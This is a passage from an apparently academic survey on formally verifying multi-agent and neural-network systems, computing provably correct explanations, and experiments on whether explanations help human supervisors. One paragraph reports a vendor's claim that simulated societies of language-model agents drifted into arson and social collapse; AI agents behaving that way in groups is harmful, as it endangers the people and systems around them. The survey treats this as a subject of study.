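Computing separate shields took much less time than computing a centralised one. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full ten-car problem, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

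With these shields, the cars learned to drive with an average gap of about 29 metres. The best policy from a standard learning method without shields kept the average gap below 19 metres but risked crashing.

A second example, a simulated chemical plant with ten storage tanks, shows that the promises may have to be stronger than the original requirement. The specification requires that no tank overflows and that the last two, which supply customers, never run dry. But one of those two can't meet demand with only its outside supplier, so its shield needs a promise that the tanks feeding it won't run dry either. Brorholt and colleagues therefore added this promise for every tank. Computing the shields took less than a second.

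They chose all the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". The cars and the tanks also have a natural order, which four cars reaching a crossroads together would lack. Each of the four may depend on the car to its right, so engineers would first have to add a rule that breaks this circular dependency.

### Proofs for any number of agents

*Parameterised verification* seeks one proof that covers a system with any number of agents, such as a warehouse fleet to which a company keeps adding robots. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that the problem is undecidable in general (Kouvaros, 2023, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*). A group of n agents can work like a computer with n cells of memory, so a question about groups of every size can include Turing's undecidable question of whether a program ever stops.

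The problem is decidable for some restricted kinds of system. For these, researchers can often compute a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that if a property holds for that many, it also holds for every larger group.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions. If a property mentions two robots, deleting all the others from a run of a larger group leaves a possible run of two robots. Conversely, adding robots that copy the first turns any run of two robots into a possible run of a larger group. The property therefore holds for a group of two thousand robots exactly when it holds for a group of two.

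The argument works only if all the robots run the same program and each action involves either one robot or all of them. The property must be a claim about every run, and it can't refer to "the next step", because when robots move in turn, such a property could be used to count them. The argument doesn't cover the charging station, because what happens there depends on how many robots plug in.

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's example, each robot moves forward along its own track, with a position sensor that may be wrong by one place. It must stop at position 2, 3 or 4, and its rule is to stop once the sensor reads 3 or more. This works for a single robot, because the sensor can't read more than 2 at position 1 or less than 3 at position 4. Kouvaros and Lomuscio then checked a property of two robots: whenever one stops, the information it has guarantees that the other is at position 2, 3 or 4.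 The table shows how long an ordinary model checker took to check this for particular numbers of robots.

| Robots | Joint states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 s |
| 90 | not computed | stopped after an hour |

The checker could handle 60 robots because it stores sets of states in a compressed form instead of listing them. But with the cutoff theorem, the result in the first row covers any number of robots, including 90.

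Kouvaros describes later results that cover more realistic groups. A cutoff always exists, and a known procedure finds it, if all the agents act at every step or if they act separately and communicate only by broadcasting to everyone. If agents also interact one at a time with their surroundings, the known procedures require that the surroundings never block an agent that is on its own. Some systems have no cutoff, typically because the number of times they can repeat a cycle depends on the exact number of agents.

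Kouvaros and Lomuscio used these methods to verify, for swarms of any size, algorithms that make robots gather in one place or forage. A related method calculates the largest share of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) addresses the same problem for an unknown number of attackers, using the example of a robot swarm approaching a position defended by a robot cannon. People wrote the rules in the swarm algorithms, so no trained network was involved.

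### Groups controlled by neural networks

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended these proofs to agents with a trained network. The method was tested on a game in which a colony needs a guard at every step. Every agent starts with 3 points of health and dies at 0. An agent loses 2 points when it guards and regains 1 when it rests, up to a maximum of 4. If no agent guards, they all lose 3. A small network, identical in every agent, determines from the agent's health whether it volunteers to guard.

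Two agents can't both survive three steps. Suppose one guards first and the other guards second. Both then have 2 points, so whoever guards next dies, and if nobody does, both die. Three agents can take turns:

| Step | Guard | Health of A | Health of B | Health of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
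| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |

After step 6 everyone's health is the same as after step 3, so under the rules of the game this cycle could repeat forever. For the trained network, the proof covers up to five steps and shows that in every group of three or more, at least two agents can stay alive that long. They won't necessarily do so, because a volunteer may still rest, and if every volunteer rests at the first step, the whole colony dies. Testing one agent could not have revealed either result.

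To cover groups of any size, the verifier represents all the extra agents as a single abstract agent. This abstract agent records which states contain at least one of the extra agents, but not how many. That is enough for the guarding game, where it matters only whether any agent guards. Even with this simplification, one check over five steps took 37 minutes for a network with only eight hidden units.

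Most work on groups of networks assumes a fixed number of agents and steps. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) models agents that use ReLU networks in environments that may respond in more than one way. According to Kouvaros, whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, so the paper limits the number of steps.

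Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, added memory, so that an agent's action can depend on what it observed earlier. They verified groups of two and four simulated agents that spread out to cover landmarks, each with a network of two layers of eight units. They checked up to nine time steps, and the computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The agents are supposed to avoid each other, but Hosseini and colleagues checked only whether the first agent reaches a landmark and whether it stays there.

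Progress on single agents was faster. For a simulated lunar lander, an older method took more than two hours to check five steps, while a newer one took about 50 seconds. For groups, proofs about trained networks still cover only a few tiny networks over a few steps.

### Populations of language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states of a group of language-model agents the way they can for robots on a track, because an agent's next action may depend on every message it has received, many of them written by other agents. Researchers can instead put the agents in a simulated world and watch what they do.

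Satya Nitta, chief executive of the AI company Emergence, described one such study in an interview with Verdict, a business news site. The company created several simulated societies with the same rules, roles, tools and starting conditions, and varied only the language model behind the agents. Nitta said that the societies became radically different after days of interaction, and that short tests of isolated tasks miss such drift. According to the study, arson and social collapse occurred in some of the societies.

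Changing only the model is a sensible design. But Nitta also said that small differences compound over time. If so, two societies with the same model might also turn out very differently. To separate the model's effect from chance, the company would need to run each society many times, and Nitta did not say how many runs there were. To show that interaction caused the trouble, it would also need to compare the societies with agents that worked alone for just as long.

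Emergence develops systems that combine language models with formal methods, and Nitta presented the study as a reason to use such systems, so this is a vendor's claim. It may well be true, since controlled simulations of much simpler learners, such as the four agents that collided thousands of times, show failures that no test of a single agent could find. Independent experiments with many repeated runs are needed to determine whether language-model agents behave worse in groups than alone, and by how much.

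### Rival makers and changing neighbours

For each proof described here, a single team of researchers knew the design of every agent it modelled. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method can handle swarms in which robots have different roles, but the verifier still needs a description of each role. Robots from rival companies will share corridors and roads without such descriptions being available.

A wrong assumption about another maker's product can invalidate a proof. In the model of the ten cars, no car brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose one of these cars is following another company's car at a distance of 50 metres, with both travelling at 20 metres per second. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which ordinary brakes can do, and stops within 25 metres. The car behind reacts a second later, brakes at its limit of 2 metres per second squared, and hits the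 stopped car at about 13 metres per second.

Companies could prevent this without publishing their networks. With assume-guarantee reasoning, each could publish a few promises, such as the hardest braking its cars will ever do, and rivals could assume those promises in their own proofs. Every company would then have to keep its promises through each software update.

Agents may also keep learning from one another. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues note that when several agents learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing, which undermines the usual proofs that learning converges. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by training agents one at a time, starting with those that depend on no others, but companies that update their fleets independently can't do that. Shields help because they limit an agent's actions whatever it has learned, but they don't constrain neighbours without shields. Such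 a neighbour may learn, for example, that a shielded car always brakes when someone cuts in front of it.

Someone also has to write the joint specification, check that the companies' promises together imply it, and decide who gives way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' centralised shield changes as few agents' actions as it can, but when either of two robots could wait, a rule still has to determine which one does. The choice hardly matters in a simulation, but between two delivery companies it affects whose parcels arrive late, so neither would want the other to write the rule. A regulator or standards body could write it, as traffic law settles who goes first at a junction, but would have to state it precisely enough for a verifier to use.

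## Computed explanations with proofs of correctness

After robots from two companies collide, an investigator will want to know why each robot turned the way it did. An explanation that names the wrong input could lead engineers to repair the wrong part. Some researchers have therefore adapted the verifiers used to check networks for safety to check explanations too. Others avoid the need for a separate explanation by building policies that people can read.

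### Why, and why not

Suppose a car follows the rule "brake if (near and closing) or fault". The car has four yes-or-no inputs: whether an obstacle is near, whether the gap is closing, whether the car has detected a fault in itself, and whether the road is wet. It detects a near obstacle, a closing gap, no fault and a wet road, so it brakes.

Write v for this input and κ(x) for the decision on any input x. An *abductive explanation* answers the question "why did the car brake?" It is a set X of features such that

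- κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X, and
- this stops being true if any feature is removed from X.

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "what would have had to be different?" It is a set Y of features such that

- κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some input x that agrees with v on all the features outside Y, and
- no smaller set inside Y has this property.

The car's decision to brake has one abductive explanation, {near, closing}, because these two facts together guarantee braking and neither is enough alone. The decision has two contrastive explanations, {near} and {closing}, because changing either fact flips it.

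Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could change the decision by altering only features outside the abductive explanation, which is supposed to guarantee the decision. A program can therefore find the smallest abductive explanation by collecting all the contrastive explanations, which are often easy to find because networks react to small changes, and then looking for the smallest set of features that overlaps with each of them.

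### Freeing one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm tries to remove each feature in turn. For the braking rule, it frees a feature and restores it if a verifier finds that the decision can now change.

| Feature freed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | No, the rule ignores it | Stays free |
| No fault | No, near and closing still force braking | Stays free |
| Closing | Yes, if the gap is not closing and there is no fault | Restored |
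| Near | Yes, if the obstacle is far away and there is no fault | Restored |

The two restored features form the explanation. If the verifier returns "don't know" for a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature, so the explanation is still correct but may be larger than necessary.

The order in which an algorithm frees features can affect the result. Suppose the car had also detected a fault. An algorithm that frees the fault first ends with {near, closing}, while one that frees "near" first ends with {fault}. Both explanations are *minimal*, meaning that no feature can be removed, but only {fault} is *minimum*, meaning the smallest possible. Finding a minimum explanation is generally much harder than finding a minimal one, as the complexity results for explanations suggest.

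*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives a medical example of why the guarantee matters. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a skin diagnosis depends only on the patient's lesions, but the model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones. The explanation is then wrong and hides a bias. A verifier would find the counterexample, and the explanation would have to include skin tone.

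### What LIME and SHAP measure

Most explanation tools in use are post hoc methods that give each feature a score. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

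Computing exact SHAP scores for the braking rule takes only a little arithmetic. If "brake" counts as 1 and "don't brake" as 0, the average output is 5/8, because 10 of the 16 possible inputs lead to braking. Revealing a feature's actual value rules out some inputs and can change the average over the rest. The feature's score is that change, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed. "Near" and "closing" each get 7/24, "no fault" gets −5/24, and "wet road" gets 0. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

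"No fault" gets a sizeable score even though it belongs to no abductive explanation. The score reflects the fact that a car without a fault is less likely to brake than an average one. But the absence of a fault did not affect this decision. The car would have braked either way because the obstacle was near and the gap was closing.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, found cases in which the ranking itself is wrong. In one, a small decision tree with four inputs outputs 1 only if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the output is 0. The last three inputs guarantee this output whatever the first one is, so the first is irrelevant. Yet its exact score is 0.172, while the others get −0.120 each, so the irrelevant input looks the most important. This happens because learning that the first input is 0 doubles the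 average output, from 3/16 to 3/8.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. For 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of input values. The problem affects at most about 10% of individual decisions. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the decision tree, for only 1.9% of the functions. These figures use exact scores, which SHAP software usually approximates. Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between the approximations and the exact scores.

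*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up by the same critics, anticipates the objections that the scores can be defined in other ways and that the examples are tiny, and argues that the large number of counterexamples is enough evidence. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a proof that such misrankings exist for functions with any number of variables. Neither argument shows how often misrankings occur in models that people train and use, which may be very different from randomly chosen functions.

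Defenders of attribution methods mostly accept that the methods are flawed but argue that they are still useful. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, calls the opposite view "explainability perfectionism". It accepts criticisms such as the lack of an agreed definition of a perfect attribution, but mainly as guidance for research. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) takes a middle position, treating it as debatable whether the axioms that justify Shapley's formula are relevant to explaining a model.

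The critics have since begun trying to repair SHAP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault is in how SHAP defines the game, not in Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes new scores meant to remove all the reported failures. One possible repair is to replace the average output with a yes-or-no test of whether the revealed features guarantee the decision. In the braking example, "near" and "closing" would then get ½ each, and the other two features would get 0. The drawback is that running this test on a neural network requires a verifier.

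Engineers can therefore reasonably use attribution scores to form hypotheses that they will test, but the scores are much weaker evidence for an investigator who has to say which input caused a crash.

### From digits to larger images

The original definition of an abductive explanation lets the free features take any value. For a photograph, that includes replacing most of it with random noise, so hardly any pixels can be free. VeriX instead lets each free pixel change by at most a set amount. It tests whether pixels can be free, starting with the least influential, since changes to those are least likely to alter the network's output.

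For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took almost three minutes to compute. Trying the pixels in random order raised the average to 294. The explanation of a handwritten 2 unexpectedly includes parts of the black background, because white marks there could turn it into a 0 or a 3. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The explanations followed the painted lines, but some also covered an empty area at the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line affected the network's estimate.

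Anchors, a popular method that picks out parts of an image by sampling, needed only 13 seconds per digit. But when the researchers replaced the rest of each image in 1,000 different ways, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations.

Two later methods compute explanations faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave alike to form a smaller network, with error bounds wide enough to contain the original's outputs. Any explanation the verifier proves for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. If a check fails, the algorithm looks for a real counterexample. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged units and tries again. The method reduced the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs.

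*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), short for "formal abstract minimal explanations", frees many pixels at once. Pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. For example, if a car brakes when either of two sensors detects an obstacle, and both do, freeing one reading changes nothing, but freeing both can change the decision. FAME therefore uses linear bounds to calculate the most that each pixel could move the output towards a wrong answer. If the right answer leads by 10, and three pixels can reduce that lead by at most 2, 3 and 7, the first two can safely be freed together, but freeing all three could reduce the lead by as much as 12 and change the answer. After each batch, FAME computes new bounds and looks for more pixels to free.

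| Method | Images | Allowed change per free pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| VeriX | Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| Merged units | Digits | 1% | 204 of 784 | 122 s |
| Merged units | Small photographs | 0.1% | 308 of 1,024 | 1,181 s |
| Merged units | Traffic signs | 1% | 231 of 1,024 | 10,235 s |
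| FAME | Digits | 5% | 122 of 784 | 5.6 s |
| FAME | Traffic signs | 1% | 322 of 1,024 | 7.4 s |
| FAME | Small photographs | 0.8% | 548 to 783 of 1,024 | 32 min |

(For the method that merges units, the pixel counts come from separate runs with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.)

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the networks, the allowed changes and the computers all differ. The merging method explained a digit network with 1,400 hidden units and a photograph network with about 4 million weights. FAME's digit and sign networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units. When both methods were run on the same four networks, FAME was 1.6 to 25 times as fast as VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, and its explanations were smaller on three of them.

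FAME's last row is for ResNet-2B, a deeper network on which the exact method ran out of time or memory. The two pixel counts come from different configurations, but both explanations keep more than half of the image. A person learns little about why a network recognised a frog from an explanation that contains 548 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

"Minimal" also means different things for different methods. VeriX uses "optimal" to mean only that no single pixel can be removed from the explanation, and guaranteeing this requires a complete verifier that never times out. If it has time to finish, the merging method ends with the explanation that the deletion algorithm would find on the full network. FAME's first phase guarantees only that its own bounds can't free another pixel, although a stronger verifier might. FAME can still find a smaller explanation than an exact method, as it did on one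 of the traffic-sign networks, because minimal explanations of the same decision can differ in size.

All three methods return an empty explanation when no allowed change to the pixels alters the network's prediction, because every pixel is then free. In one VeriX example, this happened with a handwritten 0 when the allowed change was 1%. Explaining the predictions of a very stable network therefore requires allowing larger changes, which make the proof harder.

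### Explaining a series of actions

An investigator may want to know why a robot took a whole route, not just one turn. Suppose the braking car detects a fault that never goes away once present, and it brakes at two consecutive decisions with no obstacle near. Separate explanations of the two decisions would each cite the fault. But the fault at the first decision implies the fault at the second, so the first fault reading explains both.

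*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of a run of several steps as a set of readings, possibly from different moments, that force the whole series of actions. The obvious way to compute one is to treat the run as one large network containing a copy of the original for each step. This method took about five minutes on average for simulated agents moving on a grid for up to 14 steps.

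The faster method works forward through the run. While trying to free the readings of one step, it holds all later readings at their actual values, so if any action changes, the action at the current step must change too. The verifier therefore needs only one copy of the network per check. The average time fell to about one second, and the explanations averaged 18 readings, compared with 34 when each step had its own explanation.

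To find the smallest possible explanations, they used the overlap with contrastive explanations. The search finished in 99.7% of cases and took 39 seconds on average, and the explanations averaged seven readings. For one eight-step run, five readings were enough: part of the agent's position at the start and one obstacle sensor at the sixth step. An investigator could check an explanation that short. However, the agents had only eight inputs and four actions, and the proof relies on a correct model of how each state leads to the next. For example, if the model assumes that faults persist but a fault can clear itself, one reading no longer explains two decisions.

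### Policies that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. Rudin's reason is that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong, people have to worry about the explanation as well as the model.

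Abductive explanations avoid the first part of this argument, because they make a true statement about one decision without imitating the whole model. But they don't address another of Rudin's concerns, because someone who knows why the car braked this time may still not know what it will do next.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a readable model predicted deaths from pneumonia about as accurately as the best opaque ones. The model also showed that asthma looked protective in the data, probably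 because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. Doctors could find and remove that pattern, which might have sent high-risk patients home if it had stayed hidden in a neural network.

Both examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age or previous illnesses. A pixel has no such meaning, and no one has found a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians as well as a large network does. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for decisions about loans, bail or treatment than for recognising objects in a driverless car's camera images.

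For machines that move, researchers often train a network first and then copy it into a readable form. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, copies a network into a decision tree. It lets the tree control the machine, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on those actions. It gives extra weight to states in which a wrong action would do more harm. Each path through the tree is a list of comparisons, such as "distance below 30 and speed above 15", so the tree divides the states into boxes with one action each, which a verifier can handle easily. The researchers proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. These proofs cover only the trees, so the machine has to run the tree instead of the network for them to apply.

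VIPER's tree played as well as the network on a version of Pong that supplies the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers. But the tree had hundreds of nodes, which made it hard to read. Short programs can be easier to follow. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abhinav Verma and colleagues used a network to guide a search for small programs that steer a simulated racing car. The programs drove more slowly than the network on the training track, but they steered more smoothly and worked better on new tracks. The evidence suggests that readable policies lose little performance when they have a few meaningful inputs, and lose more when the task depends on raw images.

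The tool Fanoos (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) answers questions about a network without replacing it. A user can ask "when do you move at low speed?" or "what do you do when you are close to the target?" To answer the first question, Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, bounds the network's outputs on each box, and keeps the boxes that could lead to low speed. It then describes these boxes using terms defined in advance, such as "pole angle high". The user can ask for a more or less abstract answer, and adding "usually" to a question gives a statistical answer instead of a guaranteed one.

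A guaranteed answer covers every situation in which the behaviour occurs, but it may also include some in which it never does. This suits a safety engineer who asks when a car might accelerate. An investigator should read the same answer with more care, because the inclusion of a situation doesn't prove that the behaviour occurred in it. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated Fanoos on a controller for a double pendulum and a model of computer usage, with simulated users instead of real people.

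### Proofs that nobody can read

A proof can show that a statement is true without helping anyone understand why. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to prove a result about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². They proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, all three numbers of some triple must have the same colour. This can be avoided for the numbers up to 7,824, and the proof gives no simple reason why the limit falls there. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and reading it at 1,000 characters a minute without a break would take about 380,000 years. Mathematicians can still be confident in the result because a separate program checked the proof and people can read the statement of the theorem.

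A long safety proof for a network is similar, since a supervisor can't learn from any of its cases why the car braked. This is acceptable for safety, as long as people can read the specification and trust the checker. It is less acceptable when engineers need to know what to change, because they can't work that out from "no counterexample exists". An abductive explanation is a useful compromise because it can be as short as "near and closing", though its proof may be just as unreadable.

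### Large language models

None of these methods produces proofs about large language models. To let 1,000 words of a prompt vary, a verifier would have to cover every combination of replacements. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10^4,000 such prompts, and existing verifiers can't bound the outputs of such a large network over that many prompts.

Interpretability researchers instead try to understand what happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. They found, for example, that when the model writes a rhyming poem, it often picks the last word of the next line before starting that line. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also studies a more readable substitute for parts of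 the model, and the substitute may work differently. This kind of post hoc explanation may reveal a plan that the model's written reasoning leaves out, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate or complete.

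## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Researchers use experiments to find out whether explanations help the people who read them, because no calculation can show this. They give explanations to some people and not others, then compare how well the two groups do.

### What people should be able to do

People who work with an autonomous system need to do four things, and researchers test each one differently:

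- They need to predict its next action. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people watch ten clips of a moving robot, each about ten seconds long, and say whether it will turn, go straight, stop or let a pedestrian pass.
- They need to notice its errors. Researchers plant cases in which the system is wrong and measure how far people correct it.
- They need to rely on it only when it is right. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.
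- They need to take over in time. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervise a robot arm that puts shapes into holes, and interrupt it whenever they want to correct it.

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by asking people for an estimate before and after they see the advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person's estimate moves, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If someone values a flat at $1 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and then changes their own to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5.

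Drivers can be slow to take over from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. An explanation is of little use during a takeover if it takes longer to read than the driver has to respond.

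Many robot studies ask people how they feel instead of testing what they can do. In *CoRI* (2025), for example, 16 people rated how far they agreed that they "felt confident predicting the robot's next action". People can feel confident and be wrong, but testing them on a real machine is awkward. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) paused its simulated robot to ask people questions but didn't pause the physical arm, because stopping it mid-movement would have disrupted the task and put participants at more risk.

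### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the common expectation that a simple model with visible workings helps its users catch mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Both models made the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

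The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-input model without its formula. Following the predictions would have helped on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants there.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

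Seeing the formula probably made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes because it took up their attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also got a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the formula did almost no harm. An explanation for a car's supervisor could include a similar note, for example that the road ahead looks unlike anything in the training data.

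### Explaining a learning agent

Unlike a price model, which makes one prediction at a time, a learning agent acts repeatedly, so its supervisor needs to understand its general strategy. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied AI.

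Participants watched a trained agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack, 14 times in all. They predicted each choice before seeing it. One group then saw heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's calculations. Another saw bars showing how many points the agent expected to gain or lose from each kind of event, such as damage to a friendly fort. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

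At the end, participants described how the agent chose its targets, and the researchers marked the descriptions, giving 100 points for the agent's four basic principles. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a substantial gap of about 23 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

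The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training. Only eight people noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the bars. People who saw the bars reported a higher mental load than those who saw only the heat maps.

The explanations didn't reliably help people predict what the agent would do. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests that people with both explanations had too much to consider. At one of these decisions, people without explanations could simply guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, which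 was correct. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. No group got better at predicting as the session went on.

### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

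The result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
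| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. This is a problem for human oversight because the more a system outperforms its supervisors, the less likely they are to overrule it at the right moments. However, in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is a different job from supervising a driverless car and interrupting it once a month.

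Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. That conclusion may be premature, because results varied enormously between experiments, and an average near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that harm. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect, for example, an explanation that works only with a particular kind of AI. Their data also predate agents that work unsupervised for hours.

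### Trust without accuracy

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were, for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so people did not become more accurate.

A plausible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and don't check it, because checking takes effort and a fluent explanation makes it seem unnecessary. Greater trust doesn't always show in behaviour, though. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in the model but followed it no more closely.

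Explanations help people when checking them is easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this on 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people who saw the AI's proposed route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, because following a route is easier than finding one. In easy mazes, seeing the route made no such difference.

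In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before seeing the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chooses its explanations by customer satisfaction may therefore choose ones that do less to reduce over-reliance.

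Explanations that point to faults seem more promising than ones that justify an answer. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

The best-known driving experiment, by Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015), fits this pattern. It put 64 people in a simulator of a car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers liked the reason alone best, and drove well with it. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove badly. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. These explanations were two or three words long and described the road, which the driver could see.

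### Can people read a formal specification?

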